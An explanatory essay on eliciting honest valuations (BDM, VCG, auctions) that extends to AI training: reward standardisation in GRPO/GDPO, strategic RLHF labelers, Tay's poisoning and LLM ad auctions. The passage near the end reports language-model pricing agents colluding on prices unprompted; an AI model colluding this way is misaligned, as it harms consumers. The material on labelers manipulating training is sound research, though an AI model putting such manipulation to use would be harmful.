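In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a way to elicit valuations from one person at a time. The person states the most they would pay for something, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the person buys the item at the drawn price. Otherwise they don't buy it.

Switching from policy D to policy C is worth $700 to Ana and makes no difference to Ben, so the operator could sell her that switch alone. Suppose the operator draws a price between $0 and $1,000, with every price equally likely.

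| Price drawn | Ana's gain if she states $500 | If she states $700 | If she states $900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| $600 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| $800 | $0 | $0 | −$100 |
| $950 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

As in Vickrey's auction, her answer decides whether she buys but not what she pays, so honesty is her best choice.

The reward for precision is small, though. An honest answer gains her $245 on average. An error of $50 in either direction costs her an average of $1.25, and an error of $200 costs her $20. Honesty also stops being best if the operator uses the answer for something else. For example, if the operator treats this figure as her unit and divides all her other reported dollar values by it, she gains by understating it, because her other reports then count for more.

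### A card worth two dollars

Most valuation experiments can't separate true answers from false ones, because the experimenter doesn't know what the item is worth to each participant. *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (Cason and Plott, 2014) avoided this problem by giving people a card they could exchange for $2 in cash. In the seller's version of the procedure, each person stated the lowest price they would take for the card, and sold it at the drawn price if that was at least as high as their stated price. The best answer was $2, but the procedure failed to measure even this value.

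Cason and Plott concluded that many participants had mistaken the procedure for a first-price auction, in which sellers receive the price they ask for. Suppose the drawn price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $4. A seller who believes she will receive her own asking price *s* expects

s × (4 − s)/4 + 2 × s/4

which is highest when *s* is $3. She therefore asks for $3, which would be the right answer under the rules she has in mind. Under the real rules she loses 12.5 cents on average, because she keeps a $2 card whenever the drawn price is between $2 and $3.

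Bull, Courty and colleagues broadly replicated these results in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (2019). Misunderstanding is the likely explanation, since neither lying for gain nor uncertainty about the card's value is plausible here.

### Auctions and public projects

People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions. Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, reports that people in experiments by John Kagel and his colleagues rarely bid their true value and usually bid above it. The best known of these experiments, by Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin in 1987, used affiliated values, so a bidder who valued the item highly had reason to think that the others did too. Even then, the best bid is the bidder's own value.

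Overbidding could persist because a bidder may go many rounds without noticing the mistake. Suppose an item is worth $8 to her and she bids $10. If the highest rival bid is $5, she wins and pays $5, as she would have with an honest bid. If it is $12, she loses the auction either way. She loses money only when the highest rival bid falls between $8 and $10, because she then wins and pays more than the item is worth to her.

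Experimenters have also tested the pivotal mechanism, which is VCG applied to a yes-or-no decision about a public project. They usually assign each participant a value for the project and pay them accordingly, so everyone has a definite value to report. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, explained the rule to groups of five or ten people, each of whom knew only their own value. Fewer than 10% of their bids were truthful, according to Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*. Participants did not become more truthful with practice, and Attiyeh and colleagues left the reason open.

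Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suggest that people misreport because, in any particular situation, some false report does just as well as the truth. In the earlier example, an upgrade to the assistant costs $100 and is worth $80 to Ana and $70 to Ben. If Ben reports $70, any report above $30 from Ana leads to the upgrade and a $30 charge for her. Reporting $35 gives her the same result as reporting $80, so she can't learn from this experience that $80 is the better report. It is better only for some other reports Ben might have made. When Mori and Kawagoe gave people detailed payoff tables as well as the rule, the share of truthful bids rose from 16% to 47%.

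The mechanism can also settle on a bad outcome. Suppose Ana and Ben both report $0 for the upgrade. Either could get it alone only by raising their report to $100 and paying that amount, but the upgrade is worth $80 to Ana and $70 to Ben. Neither gains by changing their report alone, so they go without an upgrade that would have left them $50 better off in total. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) note that many strategyproof mechanisms have bad equilibria like this one. They call a mechanism secure if honesty is always a best choice and every equilibrium leads to the same outcome as honesty. *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006) compared secure and non-secure strategyproof mechanisms in the laboratory, again with payoff tables.

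| Experiment | Mechanism and information | Share matching the honest strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Attiyeh and colleagues | Pivotal, rule only | Under 10% of bids |
| Mori and Kawagoe | Pivotal, rule only | 16% of bids |
| Mori and Kawagoe | Pivotal, rule and payoff tables | 47% of bids |
| *Secure Implementation Experiments* | Pivotal, payoff tables | 50% of outcomes |
| *Secure Implementation Experiments* | Secure form of VCG, payoff tables | 81% of outcomes |

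The rows measure slightly different things, but people clearly do much better when they can see what each report would earn them. Payoff tables are practical for two people and one project, but they would be enormous for an assistant with thousands of users and many policies.

### Making the best choice obvious

The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard that takes misunderstanding into account. He calls a mechanism obviously strategyproof if, at the point where an honest person and a liar would first act differently, the worst possible result of honesty is at least as good as the best possible result of the lie. People can then see that honesty is safe even if they can't work through every case.

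A sealed second-price auction fails this test. If the item is worth $8 to a bidder, she might win nothing with an honest bid but win the item for $1 with a bid of $10. To see that honesty is best, she has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid. An ascending auction passes the test. In this auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. While the price is below $8, quitting gets her nothing, and staying in until $8 can't leave her worse off. Once the price is above $8, staying in can't gain her anything.

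The order of events can matter even when the outcomes stay the same. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the assistant follows Ana's choice or Ben's. If both write down a policy before the toss, Ana might name A, lose the toss and get B, which is worth 2 to her, or name C and get C, which is worth 7. She has to work out that her ballot matters only if she wins. If the operator tosses the coin first and then asks the winner, Ana just picks what she wants if she wins.

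The operator could simplify the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure in the same way by drawing the price first and asking Ana whether she accepts it. Her answer would be easier to trust but less informative, because accepting a price of $600 shows only that the switch is worth at least $600 to her. VCG with four policies is much harder to simplify, because the price Ana faces for each policy depends on Ben's values for all of them.

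### Do people lie when it would pay?

People also miss chances to profit from lying. In *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber (2011) divided 80 people into groups of five, each with a majority of three and a minority of two. Under one proposal, each majority member would lose 20 points and each minority member would gain 40. The total was positive, so an honest group would adopt the proposal. But the three majority members could block it by each reporting −60, and none of them would pay a charge because the proposal would still fail if any one of their reports were removed.

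Everyone knew everyone else's values, so each majority member could have worked this out alone. Gantner and colleagues found little sign of collusion in the groups that couldn't communicate, even after ten rounds. When the members of each side could talk in an online chat, they colluded, and did so more as the rounds went on.

Gantner and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sebastian Kube and Clemens Puppe on the Borda count, which rewards lying more directly. Few people misreported their rankings even when they knew the other voter's preferences, and the rate rose significantly only when they knew how that person had actually voted. Ben might therefore fail to spot his profitable lie about C under min-max, or be too unsure of Ana's report to risk it. An operator shouldn't rely on this if its users can easily tell each other what they reported.

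### Does it matter whether the answer counts?

An assistant that asks for dollar values but collects no money resembles a survey. People often state higher values in surveys than they pay when money is due, a difference economists call hypothetical bias. The economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argue that honest answers depend on whether respondents expect their answers to have consequences, not on whether they make real payments.

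If Ana is certain that nobody will act on the survey, her answer makes no difference to her, so she has no particular reason to tell the truth. But suppose the survey asks whether she would pay $50 for an upgrade, and she believes that saying yes makes the operator more likely to introduce it and charge her. She should then say yes only if the upgrade is worth at least $50 to her, even though nobody collects money during the survey.

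In *Truth in Consequentiality*, Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) report a field experiment on public goods in which some participants made financially binding decisions and others made decisions with no direct financial consequences. The results suggest that people can answer truthfully without a binding payment if they think their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

This works for a yes-or-no question with a fixed price. If the operator asked Ana to name any amount, and she expected it to act on her answer without charging her, she would do best to name a huge one. People can also have a reason to lie when the operator is choosing among several policies. Under min-max, Ben's lie about C helps him only if his report counts, so telling him that it counts gives him a reason both to answer carefully and to lie.

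### Paying to gain, or accepting payment to lose

The operator could ask Ben what he would pay to get a policy or what he would accept to go without it. If he is rational and the stakes are small, the two figures should be nearly equal. In practice, the amount people would accept is usually much larger. Hammitt's *Valuing Health Risks* summarises a 2014 review of 76 studies that he wrote with Tunçel.

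| Good | Amount accepted ÷ amount paid (geometric mean) | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 6.2 | 32 |
| Health and safety | 5.1 | 41 |
| Other public goods without a market | 3.9 | 66 |
| Timing of receipt | 2.6 | 6 |
| Ordinary private goods | 1.6 | 116 |
| Lotteries | 1.6 | 53 |
| Leisure or travel time | 1.5 | 7 |
| All goods | 3.3 | 337 |

Hammitt points out that wealth limits what people can pay but not what they can demand, so the gap between the two may be reasonable when someone's life is at stake, but it is harder to justify for small benefits. If someone values money logarithmically and would pay a fraction *x* of their wealth for a benefit, they should accept 1/(1 − x) times that payment to forgo it. Someone who would pay 1% of their wealth should therefore ask for only about 1% more than they would pay. The ratio reaches 3.3 only when someone would pay 70% of their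 wealth.

Many economists explain the rest by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Cason and Plott's work suggests that misunderstanding could also produce a gap. Someone who mistakes the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure for a first-price auction will ask too much as a seller and offer too little as a buyer, even without loss aversion. *Game Form Misconceptions Are Not Necessary* assigned people at random to buy or sell and checked who had understood the procedure. As its title indicates, the gap can arise without misunderstanding. But *Private Valuation of a Public Good in Three Auction Mechanisms* found that repeating the procedure can eliminate the gap for a public good, so the gap is not simply a fixed feature of people's preferences.

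The choice of question can decide which policy wins for Ana and Ben. Suppose the operator measures each person's relative utilities with gambles, then converts that person's points into dollars at a single price. A higher price makes that person's points count for more. If the operator asks both what they would pay to move from their worst policy to their best, and they name the same sum, their points count equally and C wins. If it asks only Ben what he would accept to forgo the move, and he names 3.3 times as much, each of his points counts 3.3 times as much as Ana's and B wins. If it asks only Ana that question, and she names 3.3 times as much, each of Ben's points counts 0.3 times as much as hers and A wins.

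Asking everyone the same question would cancel the ratio only if the ratio were the same for everyone. The natural question also depends on whether a person would gain or lose from a change to the status quo. Starting from C, a move to A is a gain for Ana and a loss for Ben. In the dollar table, the move was worth $300 to Ana, and Ben would have paid $120 to keep C. If he would demand at least 3.3 times that amount, or $396, to give C up, the move fails Kaldor's compensation test, although it would pass at the ratio of 1.6 for ordinary goods. Whether Ben should have to pay to keep C or Ana should have to compensate him for losing it depends on their rights, which experiments can't determine.

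### What if there is no true value to report?

Economists who first found such inconsistencies in surveys often blamed them on the questions being hypothetical. Sugden (2022) recalls in *Debiasing or regularisation* that experimenters then found the same effects when people made real choices over familiar goods. He doubts that people have a consistent "true preference" that a better survey could uncover.

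One of his examples concerns how Ana's utility function was built. The operator asked her what chance of A, with D otherwise, she liked exactly as much as C, and she said 70%. It could instead have offered her the 70% gamble and asked which certain outcome was equally good. A consistent person would name C or something equivalent. In studies of health, people usually name something better, so the second question gives a lower utility for the original outcome. If the second question gave C a value of 5.9 instead of 7, B would beat C under min-max by 1.20 to 1.19.

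Sugden discusses one explanation, which is that people asked the first question treat the certain outcome as something they already have and the gamble as a way to lose it. He argues that neither way of looking at the choice is correct. An analyst can still adjust the answers until they fit expected utility theory, as Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001. On the reading of their method that Sugden defends, this gives public decision-makers a consistent measure that stays close to people's choices, but it does not recover what people really wanted. The decision-makers are then responsible for the standard of consistency they impose.

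The amounts people say they would pay can also vary very little with what is at stake. Hammitt presents estimates from a survey of about 2,900 Americans in which people would pay $1.36 to reduce the risk of one day of mild illness by 2 in 10,000, and only $2.57 for the same reduction in the risk of seven days of severe illness, although the loss of health is 63 times as large. In another survey, on chronic illness, people who saw the disease's name and description would pay about half as much as those who saw only the description.

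If stakeholders' answers to an assistant were this insensitive, adding up their dollars would be almost the same as counting how many people wanted each policy. Better incentives would not help someone who has no settled figure in mind. The operator could ask for each important value in more than one way and check whether the same policy wins. If B wins with one wording and C with another, the reports do not settle the choice between them, even if everyone is honest.

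## How have these methods been used to train and steer AI models?

Developers often weigh objectives in AI training without asking people to report how much they value each one. They write reward functions, programs or models that score an answer, and train a model on several scores at once. They have to choose a scale for each score, because a reward that runs from −3 to 3 will usually count for more than one that runs from 0 to 1.

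### Standardising rewards during training

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it write answers and then making the high-scoring ones more likely. In a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

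Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. Larger advantages have larger effects.

When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and apply this formula to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead standardises each reward separately and then adds the results. It then rescales the advantages across a whole batch of questions, which doesn't change the balance between the rewards.

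Suppose a model is learning to use tools such as a calendar. One reward scores correctness from −3 to 3, and the other gives 1 for the right format and 0 otherwise. (Liu and colleagues used these ranges in one of their experiments.) The model writes four answers:

| Answer | Correctness | Format | Advantage if rewards are added first | Advantage if rewards are standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
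| First | 3 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| Third | −1 | 0 | −0.63 | −1.25 |
| Fourth | −3 | 1 | −1.05 | −0.30 |

The standard deviation is 2.58 for correctness and 0.58 for format, so standardising first makes format count about 4.5 times as much relative to correctness as it did before. Training now favours the second answer most, instead of the first.

This is variance scaling, with reward functions in place of Ana and Ben and the group's answers in place of policies. It doesn't measure willingness to pay, because nobody would give up anything to move from one answer to another. As before, tripling one set of scores doesn't change the result. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already found that GRPO favours rewards with high variance, and proposed reweighting them by their variances.

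Liu and colleagues were more concerned about lost information. If two answers are scored on two rewards that are each 0 or 1, and the first answer earns neither, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second earns both, so the answer that satisfies both objectives is reinforced more strongly.

They also describe three answers. The first two earn one reward and the third earns the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives each answer an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would give nonzero advantages, but this is true only before the standardised rewards are added. Those rewards are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for one objective and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the other, so with equal weights they cancel, as Ana's and Carl's preferences did under min-max.

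### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues trained several small models with both methods. The tool-calling figures below are averages over five runs. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems. The length limit was 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool-calling accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
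| Qwen2.5 1.5B, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, MATH accuracy | 93.6% | 94.1% | 93.9% |

GDPO usually did better, though not always on accuracy, as the last row shows. On AIME, its main benefit was shorter answers with a smaller loss of accuracy than GRPO's.

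Other groups have since adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information. *Two is better than one* (2026) changed only the order of adding and standardising the rewards. Accuracy stayed at its peak when each reward was standardised first, but gradually fell when the rewards were added first. Three training libraries also offer GDPO, which makes it much closer to ordinary use than the other mechanisms in this section, though this doesn't show which released assistants it has helped to train.

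Both GRPO and GDPO are a kind of narrow scaling, because they compute new standard deviations for every question. A reward therefore gets the same spread on a question where the answers barely differ as on one where they differ a lot. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes how this can go badly wrong under GRPO when a model rarely succeeds at long tasks. If every attempt in a group fails, a tiny extra reward may be the only thing that varies. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives bonuses of 0 and 0.01 the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1.

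In those experiments, leaving out the division turned a catastrophic result into a harmless one. But when Liu and colleagues left it out of GRPO in the tool-calling task, the model never learned the required format, so leaving it out does not always work.

Adding rewards before standardising them has another weakness when objectives conflict. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that the total of two opposed rewards may hardly vary, and that dividing by this small spread turns noise into large advantages. Standardising each reward first avoids this, unless a reward is itself almost constant.

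### Equal spread does not mean equal influence

An objective's influence in training depends partly on how easy it is to satisfy, even with variance scaling, which was meant to give every objective equal influence. Liu and colleagues rewarded DeepSeek-R1 1.5B for correct answers and for short ones. Under both methods, the model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps, and its correctness fell at first.

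In tests on the 7B model, cutting the weight on length, the easier reward, to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers were too long. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only to answers that were also correct worked better. With this change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

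A fixed scale can also become less useful as training proceeds, because a reward that almost every answer earns no longer distinguishes between them. *SAW* (2026) and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) therefore both adjust the weights during training. This approach chooses weights for how much they help the model learn rather than for fairness to the objectives. That is reasonable for rewards like format and length, which have no claim to fair treatment, but it might not be if each reward represented a person.

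### Can a person mislead a system that learns by watching?

Many training methods infer what people want from what they do, but people, unlike reward functions, can deliberately misrepresent their preferences. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people carry out a task, infers their rewards from their behaviour, and then acts to maximise the total. If the robot served only one person, that person would want it to learn their preferences accurately, but when it serves several people, each may gain by misleading it.

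Their robot looks for a reward under which its own behaviour would match the average of the demonstrations. Suppose Ana wants a household robot to spend 20 minutes of each hour tidying, and Ben wants 40. If both demonstrate honestly, the robot tidies for 30 minutes. If Ben tidies for the full 60, the average becomes 40 and he gets what he wants. In general, a strategic demonstrator aims for

number of people × own ideal − sum of the others' demonstrations

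and gets as close to it as the task allows. Fickinger and colleagues computed such demonstrations in a small simulated grid. The best demonstration was sometimes honest and sometimes not, depending on what the other person wanted.

A second paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), showed that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection. Gibbard's theorem on rules that use chance applies here too, with demonstrations in place of ballots. The paper compares the problem with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the tweets people sent it, and pranksters trained it to make racist remarks in less than a day.

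Even honest demonstrations can reveal too little. If the robot sees only that Ana always chooses A and Ben always chooses B, it can't tell that both of them like C. The first paper also assumes that each person's utilities over the options add up to 1. This assumption fixes everyone's unit and is equivalent to dividing Ana's original numbers by 19 and Ben's by 22.

As a remedy, both papers propose making demonstrations matter to the people who give them. If Ben has to spend the whole hour tidying, exaggerating uses up his time, much as a payment would use up his money. The second paper gives an example with three voters and three options, in which the option with the most votes wins and a random draw breaks ties. If two voters choose different options, neither of them the third voter's favourite, an honest vote from her leads to a three-way tie. The tie is worth 1/3 to her on average, because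 her utilities for the three options add up to 1. Voting for her second choice would make it win, so she benefits from lying if that option is worth more than 1/3 to her.

If her utilities are equally likely to be any three numbers that add up to 1, she has such an opportunity in a third of cases. If she also directly receives the option she votes for, and this matters to her as much as the group's decision does, the share falls to a ninth. With a large enough direct stake, honesty is always best. Such a stake encourages honesty in people who show a robot how to do work they need done anyway. It encourages honesty much less in people who rate an assistant's answers, because they lose nothing by clicking on the worse of two answers.

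### Replacing the average with a median

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labelers usually compare pairs of answers, and the developer infers a reward function from their choices. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who make these comparisons strategically. It assumes that a labeler's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as how detailed or friendly it is.

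Their simplest attack involves two labelers and two possible answers. Here, Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about friendliness, each with a weight of 1.

| Answer | Detail | Friendliness | Total if both are honest | Total if Ana lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Ana lies by answering as if she disliked friendliness as much as she likes detail. The model then learns to give the second answer, and her reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

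A single labeler can do much worse damage by pretending to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, such as whether an answer rhymes. If the answer he slightly prefers is the only one that rhymes, a system that maximises total reported value will choose it, even if it is nearly worthless to everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the group's true total value can fall almost to zero in this way.

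They also prove that full protection can greatly reduce the total. With *k* labelers, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible total. The hard case resembles the earlier example in which 1,000 voters had different favourites and a shared second choice. This limit describes the worst case, but more data doesn't raise it, because it holds even if the developer knows every labeler's reported preferences exactly.

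They propose taking the median of the labelers' weights instead. Suppose five labelers put weights of −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 3 on friendliness. The average is 0.3 and the median is 0.5. If the first labeler claims a weight of −100, the average drops to −19.3 but the median stays at 0.5. He could change the median only by reporting a weight above 0.5, which would move it further from the weight he wants.

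The developer estimates the weights from a limited number of comparisons, so the method puts a margin of error around each estimate. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable median within those margins.

The guarantee requires the strong assumption that the model can set each feature to any level in its range regardless of the others. This rules out the attack in the table, because the developer could then have the most detail and the most friendliness in one answer. The best model also sets every feature to its maximum or minimum, depending on the sign of the median. So if the weights are known exactly and the number of labelers is odd, the method is a separate majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature, and labelers always do best by being honest. The method would not help Ana and Ben choose among four fixed policies, because they can't adjust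 one feature of a policy while keeping the rest.

When the developer has to estimate the weights, a labeler can gain a little by lying. The bound on this gain is proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per labeler, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the bound. The comparisons also have to cover every kind of model that a lie might produce, whereas most RLHF guarantees need good coverage only of the best model.

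The loss in quality has two parts, which grow roughly in proportion to

√(*d*/*k*) and *k*√(*d*/*n*)

The first part comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as labelers are added. The second part comes from estimation error and grows with the number of labelers. If the number of labelers doubles, each one has to make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

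The claim about the first part seems too optimistic. It assumes that the median approaches the average in a large group, which is true when opinions are spread symmetrically but often false when they aren't. If 60% of labelers put a weight of −0.1 on friendliness and 40% put a weight of 1 on it, the average is 0.34 and the median is −0.1. The method would then make the model as unfriendly as possible, however many labelers took part. Like any majority vote, it doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Kleine Buening and colleagues support the method with proofs, but the main paper contains no experiments.

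### Charging groups for influence over a shared model

Payments let strength of preference count again. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, imagine a company that adapts one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model, which gives a value to every possible answer. The company then trains the model to maximise

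sum over groups of (size × expected reward) − penalty for moving away from the original model

Developers commonly include a penalty to stop a model from changing too much. For the payment rules, this penalty works like the handicaps in Roberts' theorem.

Without payments, a group can almost always gain by exaggerating. The simplest lie is to understate the value of the answers it likes least. Suppose the model answers half of all questions carefully and half with a joke. A careful answer is worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, and a joke is worth 0.5 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Each of them counts as a group of one. If the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the new chance of each answer is proportional to

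original chance × *e*^(total reported reward)

where *e* is about 2.718. If both are honest, the totals are 1 for a careful answer and 1.5 for a joke, so the chance of a careful answer falls to 38%. If Ana claims that a joke is worth nothing to her, the totals are equal and the chance stays at 50%.

The payment that prevents this is a VCG charge in which the penalty counts as part of the others' total.

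| | Ana is honest | Ana lies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a careful answer | 38% | 50% |
| Value to Ana | 0.689 | 0.750 |
| Charge | 0.028 | 0.120 |
| Value minus charge | 0.661 | 0.630 |

The lie still gets Ana more careful answers, but the higher charge costs her more than they are worth.

Sun and colleagues require every reward model to have either a maximum value of 1 or values that add up to 1. Scaling reported dollar values this way would break the payments, as it did with min-max. They avoid the problem by assuming that each member's true values are already on this scale, so a group counts for more only if it has more members. The proof therefore assumes that a perfect answer is worth the same amount of money to every member of every group.

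Calculating the charges also takes a lot of computation, because the company has to train another model without each group in turn. With ten groups, it needs eleven training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can compare the final model with versions it saved during the main training run, which takes almost no extra computation but no longer guarantees that groups report honestly. Or it can train each extra model only briefly, which keeps the guarantee but may sometimes require the company to pay a group instead of charging it. Measurement error matters less, because if the mechanism's figures are always within ε of the rewards a group reports, a group of *w* people can gain at most 2*w*ε by lying about its reward model.

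One test of the mechanism used Llama 2 7B. In one case, a reward model for harmlessness stood in for one group and a reward model for humour for the other. In the second case, one reward model scored the quality of summaries and the other scored their faithfulness. The simulated groups could exaggerate their size or how much they disagreed with each other. Both lies got them a model they valued more, but in every case the charges made honesty the better choice. To save computing time, the company in the simulation chose from a fixed set of models, made by blending two that had each been trained on one reward. The test shows that simple lies can sway the choice of a real language model in a group's favour, but not whether hospitals could put a dollar value on every possible answer.

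### Selling influence over an assistant's words

Advertising is a more natural place for payments, since advertisers already bid for attention. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Duetting and colleagues, 2023) proposed a token auction, in which each advertiser has its own language model and the auction combines these models at every step of an answer. As *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) summarises it, an advertiser supplies a probability distribution over the next token and a single number as its bid. The auction combines these into one distribution, draws the token from it and sets the payments.

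The combining step can be pictured as an average weighted by bids. For example, say an answer so far ends in "fly with", and two airlines each have a model that predicts the next word. The first airline's model gives that airline's name a 90% chance, and the rival's model gives the same name 10%. If the first airline bids $2 and the rival bids $1, the name's combined chance is (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1)/3, or 63%. If the first airline raises its bid to $5, the chance rises to 77%.

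Duetting and colleagues assume very little about how advertisers value different distributions. They show that auctions with two desirable incentive properties are equivalent to ones whose combining rule is monotone, meaning roughly that a higher bid never moves the result away from what the bidder wants. They also derive a counterpart of Vickrey's second-price payment for these auctions.

These results concern the bids, and the design takes the advertisers' language models as given. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) object in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* that advertisers can easily manipulate the auction if they can misreport their models. In the example, the first airline could claim that its model gives its own name a 100% chance, which would raise the combined chance from 63% to 70% without changing its bid.

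They also point out that an advertiser might pay for most of a sentence about cheap flights and then be outbid for the word that would have been its name. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) adds that bidding on every token requires a lot of communication, and suggests bidding only on the finished text.

The mechanism that Soumalias and colleagues propose, called MOSAIC, also works with whole answers. Each advertiser reports how much each candidate answer is worth to it. The platform wants high total value for the advertisers but also wants to stay close to a reference model that serves the user. It aims for

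chance of an answer ∝ reference model's chance × *e*^(advertisers' total value / τ)

This is the same formula as in the fine-tuning example, with a number τ that the platform chooses. Raising τ keeps answers closer to those of the reference model and gives advertisers less influence. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give each of three answers to a question about learning an instrument. The first names no company and is worth nothing to advertisers. The second names a firm that sells lessons and is worth $1.00 to that firm. The third names both that firm and an instrument shop, and is worth $1.40 to the two together.

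| τ | No company | Lesson firm only | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 28% | 34% | 37% |
| $1 | 13% | 35% | 52% |

The platform can't list every possible answer, so it generates a limited number of candidates and draws one at random, with probabilities based on the formula. A reference model rarely mentions particular brands, so few of its candidates would be worth much to advertisers. The platform can instead generate candidates with a model that is given a short factual description of each advertiser, then correct for that model's tendency to mention brands more often. As the number of candidates grows, the result provably approaches the ideal distribution. The method needs only ordinary access to the models and no retraining for each question.

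Ordinary VCG charges don't suit this setting, because the proof that they reward honesty requires the mechanism to find the best outcome exactly. Soumalias and colleagues instead use payments based on work by Jean-Charles Rochet, which make honesty the best choice on average over the random draw, even with only a few candidate answers. The researchers also adjust the payments so that an advertiser's net benefit is proportional to what it contributes to the total value. An advertiser can still lose money on a particular answer. In experiments with a publicly available language model, advertisers gained on average by taking part. Using the advertisers' descriptions also increased both their value and the platform's revenue with the same amount of computing.

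These were offline tests, as were those of Sun and colleagues, so the evidence for both mechanisms is proofs and simulations. A live system would face problems that neither covers. As with VCG, the honesty proofs don't cover bidders who coordinate. Advertisers may let AI systems bid for them, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* notes that language models acting as pricing agents have reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

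The commercial motive is advertising revenue. Soumalias and colleagues note that Meta earned $132 billion from advertising in 2023, more than 97% of its revenue. But a platform needs a new mechanism only if bids are to change the assistant's answer itself, because an ordinary auction can sell advertisements in a separate box beside the answer.

In that case the user is a stakeholder who makes no report. The reference model represents her interests, and τ sets how many dollars of advertising value it takes to outweigh them. If a misleading answer is worth enough to an advertiser, the mechanism will sometimes choose it even if every advertiser reports honestly. The platform sets τ and collects the payments, so it may have a reason to set τ low.

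## Can the developer that runs the mechanism misreport?

A platform that sells influence over its answers can openly choose a rule that suits it, or announce one rule and run another. The proofs that honest reporting is in each party's interest all assume that the operator follows the announced rule. The parties often can't check whether it does, because each sees only its own report and the result.

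### Inventing the second-highest bid

In a second-price auction with bids of $10 and $8, the winner should pay $8. An operator that keeps the money could claim that someone else bid $9.99 and charge the winner that amount. She would see nothing wrong, since a rival might well have bid $9.99, and the loser would see only that he had lost. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted doing much the same to an elderly customer who bid by mail. The auctioneer charged him his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

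The VCG mechanism has the same weakness. Under the dollar values, Ana should pay $200 for policy A. Suppose the operator pretends that Ben valued the status quo, D, at $999 and everything else at nothing. A still wins, by $1,000 to $999, but Ana now owes $999. Ben pays nothing, as he would have with an honest operator. Neither could discover the fraud without talking to the other.

Akbarpour and Li call a departure from the rules safe if everything each participant sees could also have happened under the announced rules. A mechanism is credible if no safe departure leaves the operator better off than following the rules.

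The idea also applies when no money changes hands. Suppose the operator announces the min-max sum, which should select C, but prefers another policy. It can safely adopt B, because Ana and Ben will each think the other dislikes C. Adopting A would be harder to explain, because Ben knows that after his honest report A can at best tie with B. With thousands of users, each person's report limits the result far less, so almost any policy could have an innocent explanation.

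### The trilemma

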